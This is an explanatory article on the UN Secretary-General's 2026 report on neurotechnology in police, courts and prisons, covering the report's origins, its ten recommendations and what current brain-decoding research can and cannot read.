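# The UN Secretary-General's 2026 warning on neurotechnology and human rights

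## The October 2026 warning, its origin and its terms

Neurotechnology refers to devices and methods that measure, monitor, analyse, predict or modulate the nervous system. Doctors use it to diagnose epilepsy, reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease and let paralysed people use a computer. In 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres addressed a report to the General Assembly about the use of neurotechnology by police forces, prosecutors, courts and prisons, whose work the UN calls the administration of justice. Guterres warned of the risks to human rights if neurotechnology spreads in these institutions, and he asked governments to ban its coercive use.

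News accounts mix up three dates connected with the warning. The report, document A/81/351, is dated 27 August 2026. The New York Times broke the story on 8 October in an article by Jonathan Moens, which appeared in Portuguese the next day as Folha de S.Paulo's *ONU alerta para ameaça à privacidade com avanço de neurotecnologias* (2026). Moens dated the warning itself to 8 October, six weeks after the date on Guterres's report. On 15 October Claudia Fuentes Julio, the UN's Assistant Secretary-General for Human Rights, presented the report to the Third Committee, which handles human rights for the General Assembly. Global Issues' *Could your brain data be used against you?* (2026), reprinted from the UN's own news service, describes her presentation.

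### The sentence and the headline

According to Inside BCI's *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026), an article in a trade publication, Guterres began his conclusions by warning that such technology "raises profound human rights challenges when applied to the administration of justice". The warning is limited to the justice system. Guterres did not object to neurotechnology in hospitals, and he discussed consumer headsets largely because a government might obtain their recordings or a prosecutor might use them in court. He also wrote that the technology's move from the clinic into investigations, courtrooms and prisons brings significant risks, while acknowledging potential benefits.

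The phrase "mind-reading" comes from the press. In *The UN warns about ‘mind-reading’ technology*, an article for the magazine The Week, Klawans (2026) described technology that could let governments "read minds" through brainwave interfaces, then reassured readers that their inner thoughts are "mostly safe for now". Klawans quoted Guterres's sentence about justice correctly but ended the quotation just before the potential benefits. The closest reference to mind-reading in the recommendations, as Inside BCI reports them, is to decoding applications that "claim to read thoughts, intentions or memories". Decoding means using recorded brain activity to infer what a person perceives, intends or says inwardly, and the word "claim" leaves open whether any given product can do it.

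The headline and the report partly concern different dangers. A government can read minds only if the technology works. But Guterres also wrote, in a passage that Global Issues quotes, about people treating brain signals as direct indicators of thoughts, intentions or truthfulness. That can happen even if the technology doesn't work, and an innocent person could go to prison because a detective or a judge believed a worthless test. Other worries in the report, such as privacy and freedom of thought, do grow as the technology improves, so the headline has some basis, but it leaves out the harm that unreliable technology can do.

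The translations introduced a second error. In the Portuguese text and the Russian one, published by ИноСМИ as *Антиутопия близко* ("Dystopia is close", 2026), Guterres recommends that states recognise *thoughts* as highly sensitive personal data. Inside BCI and Global Issues both give the protected category as neural data. A recording of voltages on the scalp is very different from a thought, and a law can protect the recording without settling how much of the thought it contains.

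### Where the report came from

A report of the Secretary-General is a working paper for governments. The General Assembly requests one on a stated subject, UN staff collect material and draft it, and it is issued under the Secretary-General's name. Such a report can only make recommendations, and Inside BCI notes that this report's recommendations are not binding on governments and have no timetable.

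Reports like this one go to the Third Committee, one of the General Assembly's six main committees, which deals with social, humanitarian and human rights questions. Every member state has a seat. Delegates hear the reports, negotiate draft resolutions and send them to the full Assembly, usually for adoption in December. Some drafts are contentious. In the session that requested this report, delegates held a vote on Syria and argued angrily over a Russian text on Nazism, according to a United Nations press release. States can include a Secretary-General's recommendations in their next resolution, weaken them or leave them out.

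The 2026 report is part of a biennial series. In December 2022 the Assembly asked for a report on human rights in the administration of justice, including the use of digital technologies. Guterres delivered the United Nations' *Human rights in the administration of justice* (A/79/296) in August 2024. Most of its 56 paragraphs deal with artificial intelligence in courts and policing, electronic tagging and online hearings, but three near the end deal with neurotechnology. The central paragraph of the three describes most of the applications then on offer for criminal justice as "extremely problematic from a human rights perspective" and gives three examples of work in progress: brain-based lie detection, the retrieval of eyewitness testimony through "memory recovery", and estimates of a person's risk of reoffending.

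That passage contains no cases, countries or figures. Its footnote for the three examples cites an earlier UN document, a background study for a UN advisory committee, a paper by the Australian Human Rights Commission and a submission from the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for new rights over the brain. The passage also lists lie detection among applications "being researched", although Inside BCI reports that police in India had by then used a brain-wave test on suspects for well over a decade. None of the 2024 report's seventeen recommendations mentions neurotechnology by name.

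The UN General Assembly still took up the subject on 17 December 2024, when it adopted resolution 79/172, *Human rights in the administration of justice*, on the Third Committee's recommendation and without a vote. The word "neurotechnology" appears once in the resolution's 48 numbered paragraphs, in the next to last, where the Assembly asks Guterres for a new report in 2026. The request covers human rights in the administration of justice generally, "including, inter alia", the "latest developments, risks and required safeguards" for the potential use of neurotechnology and other emerging technologies.

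The UN human rights office then opened a call for input on 14 January 2026, with a deadline of 9 March, according to a listing by The Advocates for Human Rights, a non-governmental organisation. *Neurotechnology and the Governance of the Mind*, from GESDA, a Geneva foundation that tries to anticipate new science, instead attributes the call to the Human Rights Council. The difference matters because the Council is a body of 47 governments, while the office is a department of UN civil servants. The listing is more reliable on this point because it links to the office's own page.

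In January the call was still titled "Neurotechnology and other emerging technologies", but by August Inside BCI was describing a report devoted to neurotechnology. Guterres and his staff appear to have chosen that focus. The restriction to police, courts and prisons came from the Assembly, through a series that has always been about justice systems. Neither limit implies that Guterres thought brain devices were harmless in offices, schools or armies.

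Some specialists were optimistic about neurotechnology while the UN was collecting its material. The Geneva Academy's *Neurotechnologies Impacts on Civil Criminal Justice Systems* (2026), a brief from the month in which the call closed, argues that these technologies can make legal proceedings more accurate and fairer, provided that courts attend to scientific validity and constitutional safeguards. Guterres's sentence also mentions "potential benefits", but the brief describes them with more enthusiasm.

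### Was it his first warning?

Moens wrote that Guterres had warned "for the first time" that neurotechnology is advancing so fast that governments' ability to access and manipulate people's brains could one day threaten fundamental rights. Both the Portuguese and Russian versions include the words "for the first time". The claim is wrong if it means that Guterres had never raised neurotechnology before, but slightly more defensible if it refers to this exact combination of ideas.

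Guterres's earliest remark on neurotechnology in the UN's documents is a mild one in *Our Common Agenda*, his 2021 programme for the organisation. He suggested that states consider updating or clarifying how human rights standards apply to frontier issues, including neurotechnology. The UN Human Rights Council (2022) cited the remark when it took up the subject the next year. The Neurorights Foundation's *Advocacy* credits the foundation's own meeting with Guterres for his decision to treat neurotechnology as a human rights priority. The foundation has an obvious interest in claiming that influence, though the 2024 report does cite its submission in the footnotes.

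By July 2023 Guterres was blunter, calling for "robust standards for mental integrity, mental privacy and mental freedom" in a message to a conference of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. *AI-supercharged neurotech threatens mental privacy* (2023), a story by the news agency AFP that ran on Medical Xpress, quoted him describing the field as "advancing at warp speed" and saying that ethical guidelines were needed to protect human rights. The phrase "extremely problematic" followed in August 2024 and referred specifically to criminal justice.

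So Guterres had already warned about the speed, the threat to rights and criminal justice. The newspaper's "for the first time" could be defended only with regard to manipulation, since the three examples from 2024 are all about getting information out of a brain or forecasting behaviour, whereas the 2026 recommendations also deal with altering brain activity. Few readers would take the phrase so narrowly. Klawans did tell readers that the UN had raised the alarm before, but the example given, a concern about brain-computer interfaces in armies, comes from a different debate and is not a statement by Guterres.

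The warning is new mainly in the weight it gives neurotechnology. The subject previously received three paragraphs and no recommendations. It now has a whole report with ten recommendations, all about neurotechnology and some calling for outright prohibitions.

### Neurotechnology and neural data

According to Global Issues, the report defines neurotechnology as technology that measures, monitors, analyses, predicts or modulates the nervous system, and neural data as qualitative and quantitative data about the nervous system's "structure, activity and function". In 2024 Guterres had used an older definition from the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, which covered devices and procedures that "access, monitor, investigate, assess, manipulate and/or emulate" neural systems. The newer definition adds prediction, which suits a report about justice systems, where one intended use is forecasting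 reoffending.

Both definitions are wide. A hospital scan that shows a tumour is neural data because it records structure, even though nobody could extract a thought from it. The nervous system also extends well beyond the brain, so a wristband that picks up the nerve signals that move the hand arguably counts too. A wide definition makes it hard for a manufacturer to escape a rule by renaming its product. But it also puts recordings that differ enormously in what they reveal into one legal category, and most of that difference comes from the way they were made.

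**EEG**, or electroencephalography, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Neurons produce minute currents, and when many neighbouring cells in the brain's outer layer are active in step, those currents add up to a voltage the electrodes can detect, typically tens of millionths of a volt. EEG can follow changes from one thousandth of a second to the next, but it locates their source poorly because the skull and scalp smear the signal over several centimetres. Activity deep in the brain barely registers. A blink or a clenched jaw can obscure the brain's signal, so researchers often repeat the same stimulus dozens of times and average the results to find the response. EEG is also cheap and portable. A laboratory cap may have 64 electrodes or more and a consumer headband only a handful, but both work in an ordinary room, including a police interview room.

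Functional magnetic resonance imaging, or **fMRI**, measures neural activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Active brain tissue draws in oxygen-rich blood, which has slightly different magnetic properties, and the scanner maps the difference. The map is far sharper than EEG's and covers the whole brain, including deep structures, in volume units two or three millimetres across. But each unit contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, and the blood response peaks roughly five seconds after the activity that caused it. The machine weighs several tonnes and needs a shielded room. The person inside must lie still, and a few millimetres of head movement can ruin a scan, so an unwilling subject can easily resist.

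**Implanted electrodes** bypass the skull. Surgeons can lay a thin sheet of contacts on the surface of the brain, which locates activity to within millimetres, or push fine electrodes into the tissue to detect the firing of single neurons. No other method used in humans matches this combination of speed and precision. But a device with a thousand electrodes samples only a small patch of the brain, which has some 86 billion neurons. Because implants require brain surgery, they are used in patients, mostly people with epilepsy, movement disorders or paralysis. The most impressive brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a device, use implants. The achievements Moens listed for brain-computer interfaces include writing sentences by imagining the movements of handwriting and playing chess online by thought.

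The trade-off between precision and ease of use matters for everything Guterres wrote about. The most precise instrument requires an operation, and the next most precise requires a hospital scanner and a cooperative subject. The one that police could most easily use on a suspect gives the blurriest picture. A news story that moves from a paralysed patient's implant to a suspect in a headset is describing two instruments with very different capabilities.

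All three methods record brain activity, whereas stimulation changes it. Deep brain stimulation sends pulses through implanted electrodes and is an established treatment for Parkinson's disease. Transcranial magnetic stimulation uses a coil held against the head, whose magnetic pulses set off currents in the tissue beneath. A third technique passes a weak current, usually one or two thousandths of an ampere, between pads on the scalp, and its effects vary considerably from person to person. These techniques are collectively called neuromodulation. Some implants both record and stimulate, such as those that detect the start of an epileptic seizure and deliver a pulse in response. Recording and stimulation raise different legal concerns. A recording may reveal private information about a person or mislead a court, while stimulation acts on the person directly, even if no one learns anything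 from it.

Machine learning matters to all of these methods because raw brain signals are almost impossible to interpret by eye. To decode them, researchers record a person's brain activity while they know what that person is seeing, hearing or trying to do, and train a model to infer this from the activity. They then apply the model to new recordings. Similar models can decide when an implant should deliver a pulse. Mariagrazia Squicciarini, a UNESCO economist, said in 2023 that algorithms able to learn from data had "supercharged" the field, as Dawn's *AI supercharged neurotech threatens mental privacy warns Unesco* reported. Better models can extract more information from the same electrodes, so a recording may reveal more years after it was made. They also have the weakness that Guterres described in 2024 for artificial intelligence in general: their output is extrapolated from past data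 and may be wrong, and companies often keep the workings secret. A defendant who wanted to dispute a decoder's output would need to know whose brain data it was trained on and how often it had been wrong.

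## What the report asks governments to do

Two of Guterres's ten recommendations call for bans, one on coercive use of neurotechnology and the other on its use for torture and social control. Three more set conditions for uses that remain lawful, covering consent, scientific review of evidence, and neural data. The other five include requests about regulation and the conduct of companies. The recommendations rest on both scientific and legal claims.

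### From brain signals to a ban

The argument starts from the scientific premise that a brain signal is not a thought. Guterres wrote, in a passage that Global Issues quotes, that neurotechnology "accesses, measures and analyses brain signals". Anyone looking for an intention or a lie has to infer it from those signals. For example, an EEG might show that a suspect's brain responds more strongly to a photograph of the murder weapon than to photographs of other knives. The response may be real, but the voltage could look the same whether the suspect had used the knife, seen it on the news or owned one like it.

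The next premise is that people who treat signals as thoughts will misjudge the person the signals came from. This is partly a worry about error, such as a wrongful conviction. But Guterres goes further, writing that the practice could "undermine how we understand and value each of us as human beings". That is a claim about dignity, which no experiment could settle, and it would apply even to a test that gave the right answer. A judge who set a man's sentence based on an accurate scan, without weighing what the man did or had to say for himself, would arguably be treating him as an object to measure.

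The next premise is that refusing has consequences in the justice system. A patient who declines a brain scan can go home, but a suspect who declines may stay in the cell, and a prisoner may wonder how refusing will affect the parole board's decision. Guterres describes justice settings as constrained and coercive, according to Inside BCI. This is also a factual claim, but it is about police stations and prisons, and neuroscience has no bearing on it.

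The last premise is that people keep their legal rights when the police suspect them or a court convicts them, and that a state puts several of those rights at risk when it forcibly intrudes on someone's brain activity. Fuentes Julio listed dignity, privacy, freedom of thought, fair trial rights, liberty and protection from ill-treatment when she presented the report. Most of these appear in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main treaty behind the report's legal claims. Guterres concludes that states should ban coercive uses and tightly control all others.

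A government can ban coerced brain tests without first deciding how well decoding works, because there is a case for the ban either way. If brain signals reveal little about thoughts, a test based on them is unreliable even when the suspect agrees to it, which is a reason to keep all such results out of court. If decoding improves, the case for the ban rests on privacy instead.

The premise about custody is more problematic. If refusing has such serious consequences for prisoners, it is hard to see how their consent could ever be free, and the argument seems to support keeping neurotechnology out of criminal justice altogether. The Australian Human Rights Commission has come close to that position, recommending a moratorium on such use until the Australian Law Reform Commission has held an inquiry. Guterres would permit use with consent but make that consent hard to establish.

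The best argument for his choice is probably that some defendants want the evidence. In India, according to Inside BCI, some suspects ask police for Brain Electrical Oscillation Signature profiling (BEOS), an EEG test, in the hope of clearing their names. A moratorium would prevent them from taking it, and a state needs a good reason to deny accused people evidence that they think will help them. It would have a good enough reason if the test didn't work. The scientific premise therefore matters a great deal for consensual use, even though the ban on coercion doesn't depend on it.

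### What a ban on coercion would leave

Guterres asks states to prohibit the "compulsory or coercive use" of neurotechnology in the administration of justice. According to Inside BCI, he names five uses: deception detection, prediction, decoding, neuromodulation and cognitive surveillance. The list is illustrative, so the ban would also cover other coercive uses, including ones not yet foreseen. A court-ordered test is plainly compulsory, but "coercive" is broader and vaguer, so the ban's scope depends mostly on how much pressure a legislature counts as coercion.

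India already has something close to such a ban for deception detection. In a BEOS test, a suspect wears an EEG headset and listens to statements about the crime while software looks for signs that the suspect experienced the events. India's Supreme Court ruled in 2010 that forcing a related brain-wave test on anyone breaches the constitutional protection against self-incrimination. Police may still test a suspect who consents, provided a magistrate records the consent. Under Guterres's wording, a willing suspect could likewise take a brain-based lie test, and the ban would not require the test to be reliable.

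Applied to prediction, the ban would stop a court from ordering a scan to estimate whether someone will offend again. A defendant could still offer a favourable scan at sentencing, or a prisoner could bring one to a parole hearing, and these voluntary scans can weaken everyone else's right to refuse. If the prisoners with the most favourable scans all volunteer them, the parole board has some reason to think worse of those who don't. Prisoners with middling scans then have a reason to volunteer theirs too, which makes the remaining refusals look even worse. Eventually the board can infer almost as much from a refusal as from a scan, even though nobody was forced to provide one. A legislature could prevent this only by telling boards to draw no conclusion from a refusal, or by excluding the scans.

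The ban on coercive decoding covers applications that claim to read thoughts, intentions or memories. It would still allow a witness to volunteer for a memory-retrieval technique, which is worrying if the technique produces false results with high confidence. It would also allow a paralysed witness to testify through a brain-computer interface. That witness has decided what to say and uses the decoder to say it, much as another witness might use an interpreter. A ban on all decoding in court, even with consent, would prevent some people who have no other way to communicate from testifying.

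The remaining uses of **neuromodulation** are mainly medical. A prisoner with Parkinson's disease could keep a deep brain stimulator, and a prisoner with depression could accept magnetic stimulation from a doctor. The difficult case is a bargain, such as a judge offering a shorter sentence to an offender who agrees to stimulation meant to reduce aggression. The offender can refuse and serve the ordinary term, so one could call this an offer rather than a threat. But the state sets the ordinary term, and someone facing ten years might accept almost anything. Above all, legislatures need to spell out whether "coercive" includes such bargains.

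Guterres's wording on **cognitive surveillance** is weaker than the rest because it covers only "arbitrary or unlawful" surveillance and monitoring, which echoes the Covenant's article on privacy. Under that article, a state may interfere with privacy if a law allows it and the interference is reasonable in the circumstances. A government could therefore pass a law letting prisons use headbands to monitor inmates' attention or agitation, and argue that the programme was neither arbitrary nor unlawful. The consent recommendation would still limit such a programme, because it covers any use in a justice setting. Covert monitoring could never meet that recommendation, because people can't agree in advance to something they don't know about.

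This ban would not affect some work on police use of neurotechnology that is already under way. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, has formed a partnership with the UN Office on Drugs and Crime to look for opportunities for "responsible use of neurotechnology in law enforcement", as well as risks, misuse and legal issues. The two bodies also announced a worldwide call for submissions. One UN office is exploring how police might use the technology while the Secretary-General asks for prohibitions. These efforts are consistent as long as "responsible" use excludes coercion, but they show that Guterres's recommendations would regulate a market for police neurotechnology without necessarily closing it.

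### Torture, social control and tainted evidence

The other ban Guterres recommends has no exception for consent. It covers the use of neurotechnology for torture or ill-treatment, and for any kind of social control or coercive behavioural conformity. The ban on torture adds little to existing law, which forbids torture by any instrument. The ban on "social control" is more ambitious and much less clear. Criminologists use the phrase for all the ways a society gets people to follow its rules, including police and prisons. If the phrase is read that broadly, the ban would forbid brain stimulation to reduce reoffending, even for a prisoner who had sought it out. Guterres more likely meant something like a state using brain devices to enforce obedience, but if a statute copied his phrase, judges would have to decide what it covered.

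Under the same recommendation, courts should refuse neural data obtained through torture or ill-treatment, or by violating the rights to freedom of thought and opinion. The UN Convention against Torture already bars statements made under torture from any proceedings, except as evidence against the accused torturer. A brain recording may not count as a "statement", because the person didn't say anything, so Guterres's rule would fill a gap. Inside BCI's account of the rule mentions no exception for prosecuting the torturer. A legislature would want one, since the log of a device that guards used to hurt a prisoner might be the best evidence against them.

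Guterres says brain signals are not direct indicators of thoughts, so a prosecutor could argue that a brain recording contains no thoughts and that collecting it can't have violated anyone's freedom of thought. One reply is that the right also protects people from punishment for thoughts that others merely attribute to them, so an attempt to read a mind can violate it even if the attempt fails. That reply seems right, but it depends on how lawyers interpret the right, not on brain science. Privacy is also missing from the exclusion as reported. Recordings that police took from a headset company without permission would stay out of court only if a judge found a violation of freedom of thought or opinion, or if national law excluded them on other grounds.

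### Conditions for everything else

Guterres's standard for any remaining use is "free, prior, informed, explicit and revocable consent". Officials must fully disclose the risks, and the person must have access to an independent lawyer of their own choosing and a way to seek redress. Any claim that the person consented should meet the highest evidentiary standards. Inside BCI doesn't report what standard that would be. It would probably be proof beyond reasonable doubt, with the burden on the police or prison, but a country could adopt the wording and apply a weaker standard.

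Revocable consent is hard to put into practice. A suspect who changes her mind halfway through a test can take off the headset, and the police must stop, but by then they have twenty minutes of recording. If they may keep and analyse it, revoking consent achieves little. If they must delete it, a suspect could wait to see how the test went before deciding whether to withdraw. Perhaps the fairest rule is to let people withdraw consent at any point before anyone analyses the data.

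Requiring explicit consent works less well in civil cases. The UN human rights office asked for submissions on both civil and criminal justice, according to the Center for Global Law and Justice's *Call for Input, OHCHR (neurotechnology in the administration of justice)*. Guterres's report mentions Canadian courts that considered neuroscientific evidence in end-of-life decisions, according to the University of Ottawa's *UN report cites Professor Jennifer Chandler’s research on neuroscientific evidence in law*. In such a case, the patient may be unconscious and so unable to give explicit consent, and a brain scan may be the main evidence of whether any awareness remains. The rule therefore needs a provision for relatives and guardians, unless a hospital scan that later reaches a judge doesn't count as use in a justice setting.

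In his recommendation on scientific evidence, Guterres calls for rigorous independent review before a court admits results from neurotechnology. Reviewers would check whether a test is valid, meaning that it measures what its maker claims, and reliable, meaning that it gives the same answer when someone repeats it. A lie detector that actually detected nervousness could be highly reliable and still invalid. They would also check whether the results are reproducible, meaning that other laboratories get them too, and whether the test suits the context and population concerned. A good deal of promising research might fail this last check. A test that worked on laboratory volunteers, who usually have slept, feel safe and lose nothing if caught lying, may not work on a suspect who, after a night in custody, may be exhausted, frightened or on medication.

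This review covers evidence that someone proposes to bring to court, but police can use a test before then. A detective might use the result to decide which of two suspects to pursue, or to press for a confession by telling a suspect he failed, and never show the recording to a judge. For such cases Guterres relies on the consent rule and on a separate request for oversight, monitoring and public reporting wherever a state lawfully uses the technology. Public reporting could be useful if it included error rates, since readers would learn very little from a count of tests alone.

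The recommendation on neural data applies most widely outside the justice system. States should treat neural data as highly sensitive personal data, give it the highest level of legal protection, and limit every stage from collection to resale. They should also provide remedies and independent oversight. Guterres recommends this because medical tools and data are being put to new uses in the courtroom without appropriate safeguards. Someone who had a scan for headaches or bought a headset for a game did not consider how a prosecutor might use the data.

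The data recommendation, as Inside BCI describes it, calls for limits rather than a ban. Companies could still sell neural data within the rules a state set, and police could still obtain recordings with a court order. But if "any use" in the consent rule includes the use of existing recordings, police could also need the person's consent, which they don't normally need to search a house once they have a warrant. Governments will have to decide whether a warrant is enough for brain data.

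### Regulators and companies

One of the other five recommendations is that states set up regulatory frameworks for neurotechnology in their justice systems. Inside BCI reports that the frameworks should cover development by companies as well as use by the state. A law that applied only to police officers would miss many of the important choices, which a company makes before any police force buys its product. The company decides whose brain data to train the software on, what score counts as a positive result, and whether outsiders can examine the method.

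Guterres also wants states to urge neurotechnology companies to carry out human rights due diligence. The term comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. A company that follows them looks for ways its business could harm people's rights, acts to prevent or reduce the harm, checks whether its measures worked and reports on them publicly. For example, a headset maker might first ask which governments could demand its recordings. It might then process the signals on the device and store nothing on its servers, so that it has no recordings to hand over.

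Guterres's mildest request is that governments ask companies to do their own due diligence. A firm that sells mainly to police forces has a reason to find little wrong. Due diligence is more promising for makers of medical and consumer devices, most of whom don't want their products used in interrogations and could lose customers if they were.

### Benefits and reception

Fuentes Julio told the Third Committee that neurotechnology holds significant promise, particularly for medical and assistive uses. Courts also use it in ways less alarming than lie detection. According to the University of Ottawa, Guterres cites Jennifer Chandler, a law professor there, on how Canadian courts have considered neuroscientific evidence in criminal and civil cases without treating it as decisive. Chandler's 2015 study looked at its use in criminal sentencing. The Geneva Academy adds that it is used in claims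 for neurological harm, where a claimant has to show that an accident injured the brain.

These uses all rely on a modest inference. The scan is evidence of an injury, and an expert can explain what such injuries tend to do, without anyone claiming that the scan contains a thought. The Canadian practice of weighing brain evidence alongside everything else is close to what follows from Guterres's first premise, and it suggests that courts can use neuroscience sensibly when the claims made for it are limited.

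The UN human rights office, which also gathered material for the report, has so far been its main public advocate. Fuentes Julio emphasised marginalised groups and the large volumes of neural data that technology companies collect. Global Issues' account of the session includes no reply from any government. This is weak evidence of governments' views, but it means the account contains no state's position to compare with its later conduct.

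Researchers welcomed the report in general terms. Connected Minds' *Advancing Neurotechnology Through Responsible, Human-Centred Innovation* (2026), a statement from a Canadian research programme led by York University, said that the report had drawn worldwide interest. The programme, a $106 million investment, called for an "adaptable yet structured innovation environment" and for involving people with neurological conditions in policy. Those aims fit the concessions in Guterres's report more closely than its prohibitions, and a research programme can support safeguards in general without deciding whether a prisoner should be able to trade a brain scan for an earlier release.

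The Neurorights Foundation, an advocacy group, had pressed the UN to set global standards and clarify how international law applies to the brain, and the recommendation on neural data partly meets that request. The clearest alternative is still the Australian Human Rights Commission's moratorium, which would keep neurotechnology out of criminal justice while lawyers and scientists examined it, whereas Guterres would let consensual uses continue under review. The choice between them depends largely on how often the tests are wrong and whether courts would notice the errors.

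## What brain decoding can and cannot read

Researchers train a decoder on brain recordings matched to known words, then test it by comparing its output for new recordings with the correct words. Most current systems also include a language model, software that estimates how likely each word is to follow the ones before it. The brain recording narrows the choice of words, and the language model helps turn the remaining options into a sentence.

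Anyone who wants to use the output as evidence needs to know how much each part contributed. Let r be a recording and w a candidate sentence. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives

P(w | r) ∝ P(r | w) × P(w)

P(w) is the language model's estimate of how likely people are to produce the sentence, and P(r | w) measures how well the recording fits it. The decoder outputs the sentence with the highest product of the two. A clear recording fits the right sentence far better than the wrong ones, so the brain data determine the output. But if the recording is noisy, every sentence fits about equally well, and the decoder outputs a grammatical sentence that people often say. Many newer systems feed brain signals straight into a language model without calculating the two terms separately, but they have the same weakness.

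### Speech, inner speech and thought

News reports tend to use "thoughts" for several different things. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey of the field by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), sorts experiments by what the participant is doing. In attempted speech, a paralysed person tries to talk, and the electrodes pick up commands to muscles that no longer respond properly. In inner speech, a person says words silently without trying to move. In perceived speech, the person listens or reads, so the words come from outside.

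Perceived speech is the easiest to study because researchers choose the words and know when each one occurs. Decoding it would be nearly useless in an interrogation, since detectives already know what they have played to a suspect. The same is true of decoding images that someone is looking at. Image decoding began with single objects and still pictures, and *Mind captioning* extends it to written descriptions of whole scenes, using fMRI.

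A detective would want to read an unprompted thought or a memory of the night of the crime, but researchers lack the data to train a model to do this. Jain (2026) points out in *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* that nobody can collect recordings of a person's spontaneous inner monologue paired with the right words. Only the thinker knows the words, and stopping to report them interrupts the monologue. Researchers therefore train a model on something else, such as stories or cued phrases, and test whether it also works on spontaneous inner monologue.

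### The 2023 decoder and its privacy tests

The best-known test of this kind came from Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin in 2023. Three people listened to stories in an fMRI scanner. NIH, the US agency that funded the work, reports in *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023) that the training data came from members of the lab. These volunteers were highly cooperative. Huth said in UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* that a person must spend up to 15 hours in the scanner, perfectly still and paying attention, before the system works well.

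The researchers first fitted a model that predicts brain activity from words. To decode a new scan, they had a language model propose continuations of a sentence, predicted the brain activity each one should cause, and kept those that best matched the scan. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) describes this procedure as a beam search, in which the software extends several partial sentences at once and drops the poorer ones as it goes.

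Tang's decoder produced the gist of a story in different words. Researchers usually measure exact wording by the **word error rate**, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words in the correct text. In a later comparison that Yang and colleagues report, the decoder's rate was 97%. Even so, independent readers of the decoded text could answer questions about the original story, because a paraphrase may keep the meaning while getting almost every word wrong. For example, "He left before the police came" and "by the time officers arrived the man was gone" share hardly any words.

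That kind of accuracy would not be good enough for a court. Yang and colleagues warn that measures of similar meaning may give a high score to a paraphrase that changes a name or drops a negation. "I took the money" and "I never took the money" are about the same subject, but the difference could decide a trial.

Tang's team showed that the brain data mattered, because decoding fell to chance when they replaced the scores from the brain with random ones. They also tested whether the decoder worked on imagined speech. Participants silently told five one-minute stories, and the researchers compared the decoded text with recordings of the same people telling the stories aloud. The decoder recovered some of the meaning, as it did with silent films. But the participants were following instructions and rehearsing known material, which is very different from letting their minds wander.

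In privacy tests, the decoder produced unintelligible output when researchers ran it on people who had not trained it. The researchers also asked trained participants to resist. Thinking of animals or silently telling a different story "easily and completely" defeated the decoder, according to UT Austin. Only three people took part in this test, all volunteers following a suggested tactic, so it can't show how well a frightened suspect could resist for several hours. Still, the tactics need no equipment or special skill, and a lawyer could quickly explain them to a suspect.

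Training a decoder for a new person has since become easier. *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities* (Tang and Huth, 2024) tested whether a decoder trained on other people could be transferred to someone new. The new person is shown the same material as the people the decoder was trained on, such as a film, and a model learns to convert the new person's brain patterns into theirs. The converted data can then go into the existing decoder. *AI Brain Decoder Moves Closer to Real-World Use for People With Aphasia* (Airhart, 2025) reported that this cut the new person's time in the scanner from 16 hours to about one. The films can be wordless, which matters medically because people with aphasia often have trouble understanding speech.

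A decoder can now use other people's brain data to work on someone who hasn't spent days training it, though that person still has to lie still in the scanner and watch what is shown. However, *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition*, which had 13.5 hours of data from each of eight people, found it more effective to collect a lot of data from each person than to add people.

### Typed sentences

The largest recent gains without surgery come from decoding what people type, using magnetoencephalography (MEG). MEG uses a helmet-like scanner to detect the tiny magnetic fields that active neurons produce. It is about as fast as EEG and considerably sharper, because the skull distorts these fields very little. Researchers at Meta used both MEG and EEG to build Brain2Qwerty, a system that recovers sentences from the brain activity of people typing them.

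*Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first version. Thirty-five skilled typists in Spain read a sentence of five to eight words, waited 1.5 seconds, and typed it from memory without seeing the letters appear. For each keystroke, the software analysed half a second of brain activity, and a language model then corrected the letters. The preprint, *Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), reported that 32% of characters were wrong with MEG and 67% with EEG. When the study appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026, the MEG figure was 29%, and 18% for the best participant.

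Version 2 followed in June 2026. For *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each while they typed 22,000 sentences in total. The average word error rate was 39%. For the best participant it was 22%, and for about half of that person's sentences the decoded text had at most one wrong word. Unlike the first version, version 2 did not need the exact time of every keystroke.

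Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) calls Brain2Qwerty "capable of real-time sentence decoding" and compares its 61% word accuracy with 8% for other non-invasive methods. The progress is real, but the comparison overstates it if the other methods had a harder task. The Decoder's news report *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants* disputes the real-time claim and says the useful signal comes mainly from the part of the brain that controls the fingers. Brain2Qwerty mostly recovers movements that the typist has decided to make and is making. If the typist is healthy, a camera above the keyboard would be a better way to find out what they are typing.

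Decoding is less accurate when there are no movements to follow. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, pooled EEG and MEG data from 723 people who read or listened to five million words. Yang and colleagues report that the correct word was among the model's top ten out of 250 candidates 37% of the time, against 4% by chance. This is strong evidence that the recordings contain information about individual words, but the accuracy is low for transcription. Even *Technical Report MEG2text* (November 2026) uses a benchmark in which the software is given the time a heard word began and ranks fifty possible words.

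### Inner speech from implants

Implanted electrodes give far better results, at least when the person is trying to speak. In the best case Yang and colleagues found, a participant used an implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, including idle time, and produced almost two million words at about 56 words a minute. When the participant copied set sentences, the system got 99.2% of the words right. But results vary widely between patients. In another 2026 study, of a person on a ventilator who had long been unable to speak, the word error rate was 48% even in the best session with an unrestricted vocabulary.

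These systems decode words that the user wants to say. The question for mental privacy is whether the same electrodes also pick up words that the user wants to keep private. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, *Cell*, 2025) tested this in four people with electrodes in the motor cortex, which controls movement. Motor neurone disease or a stroke had left all four unable to speak intelligibly.

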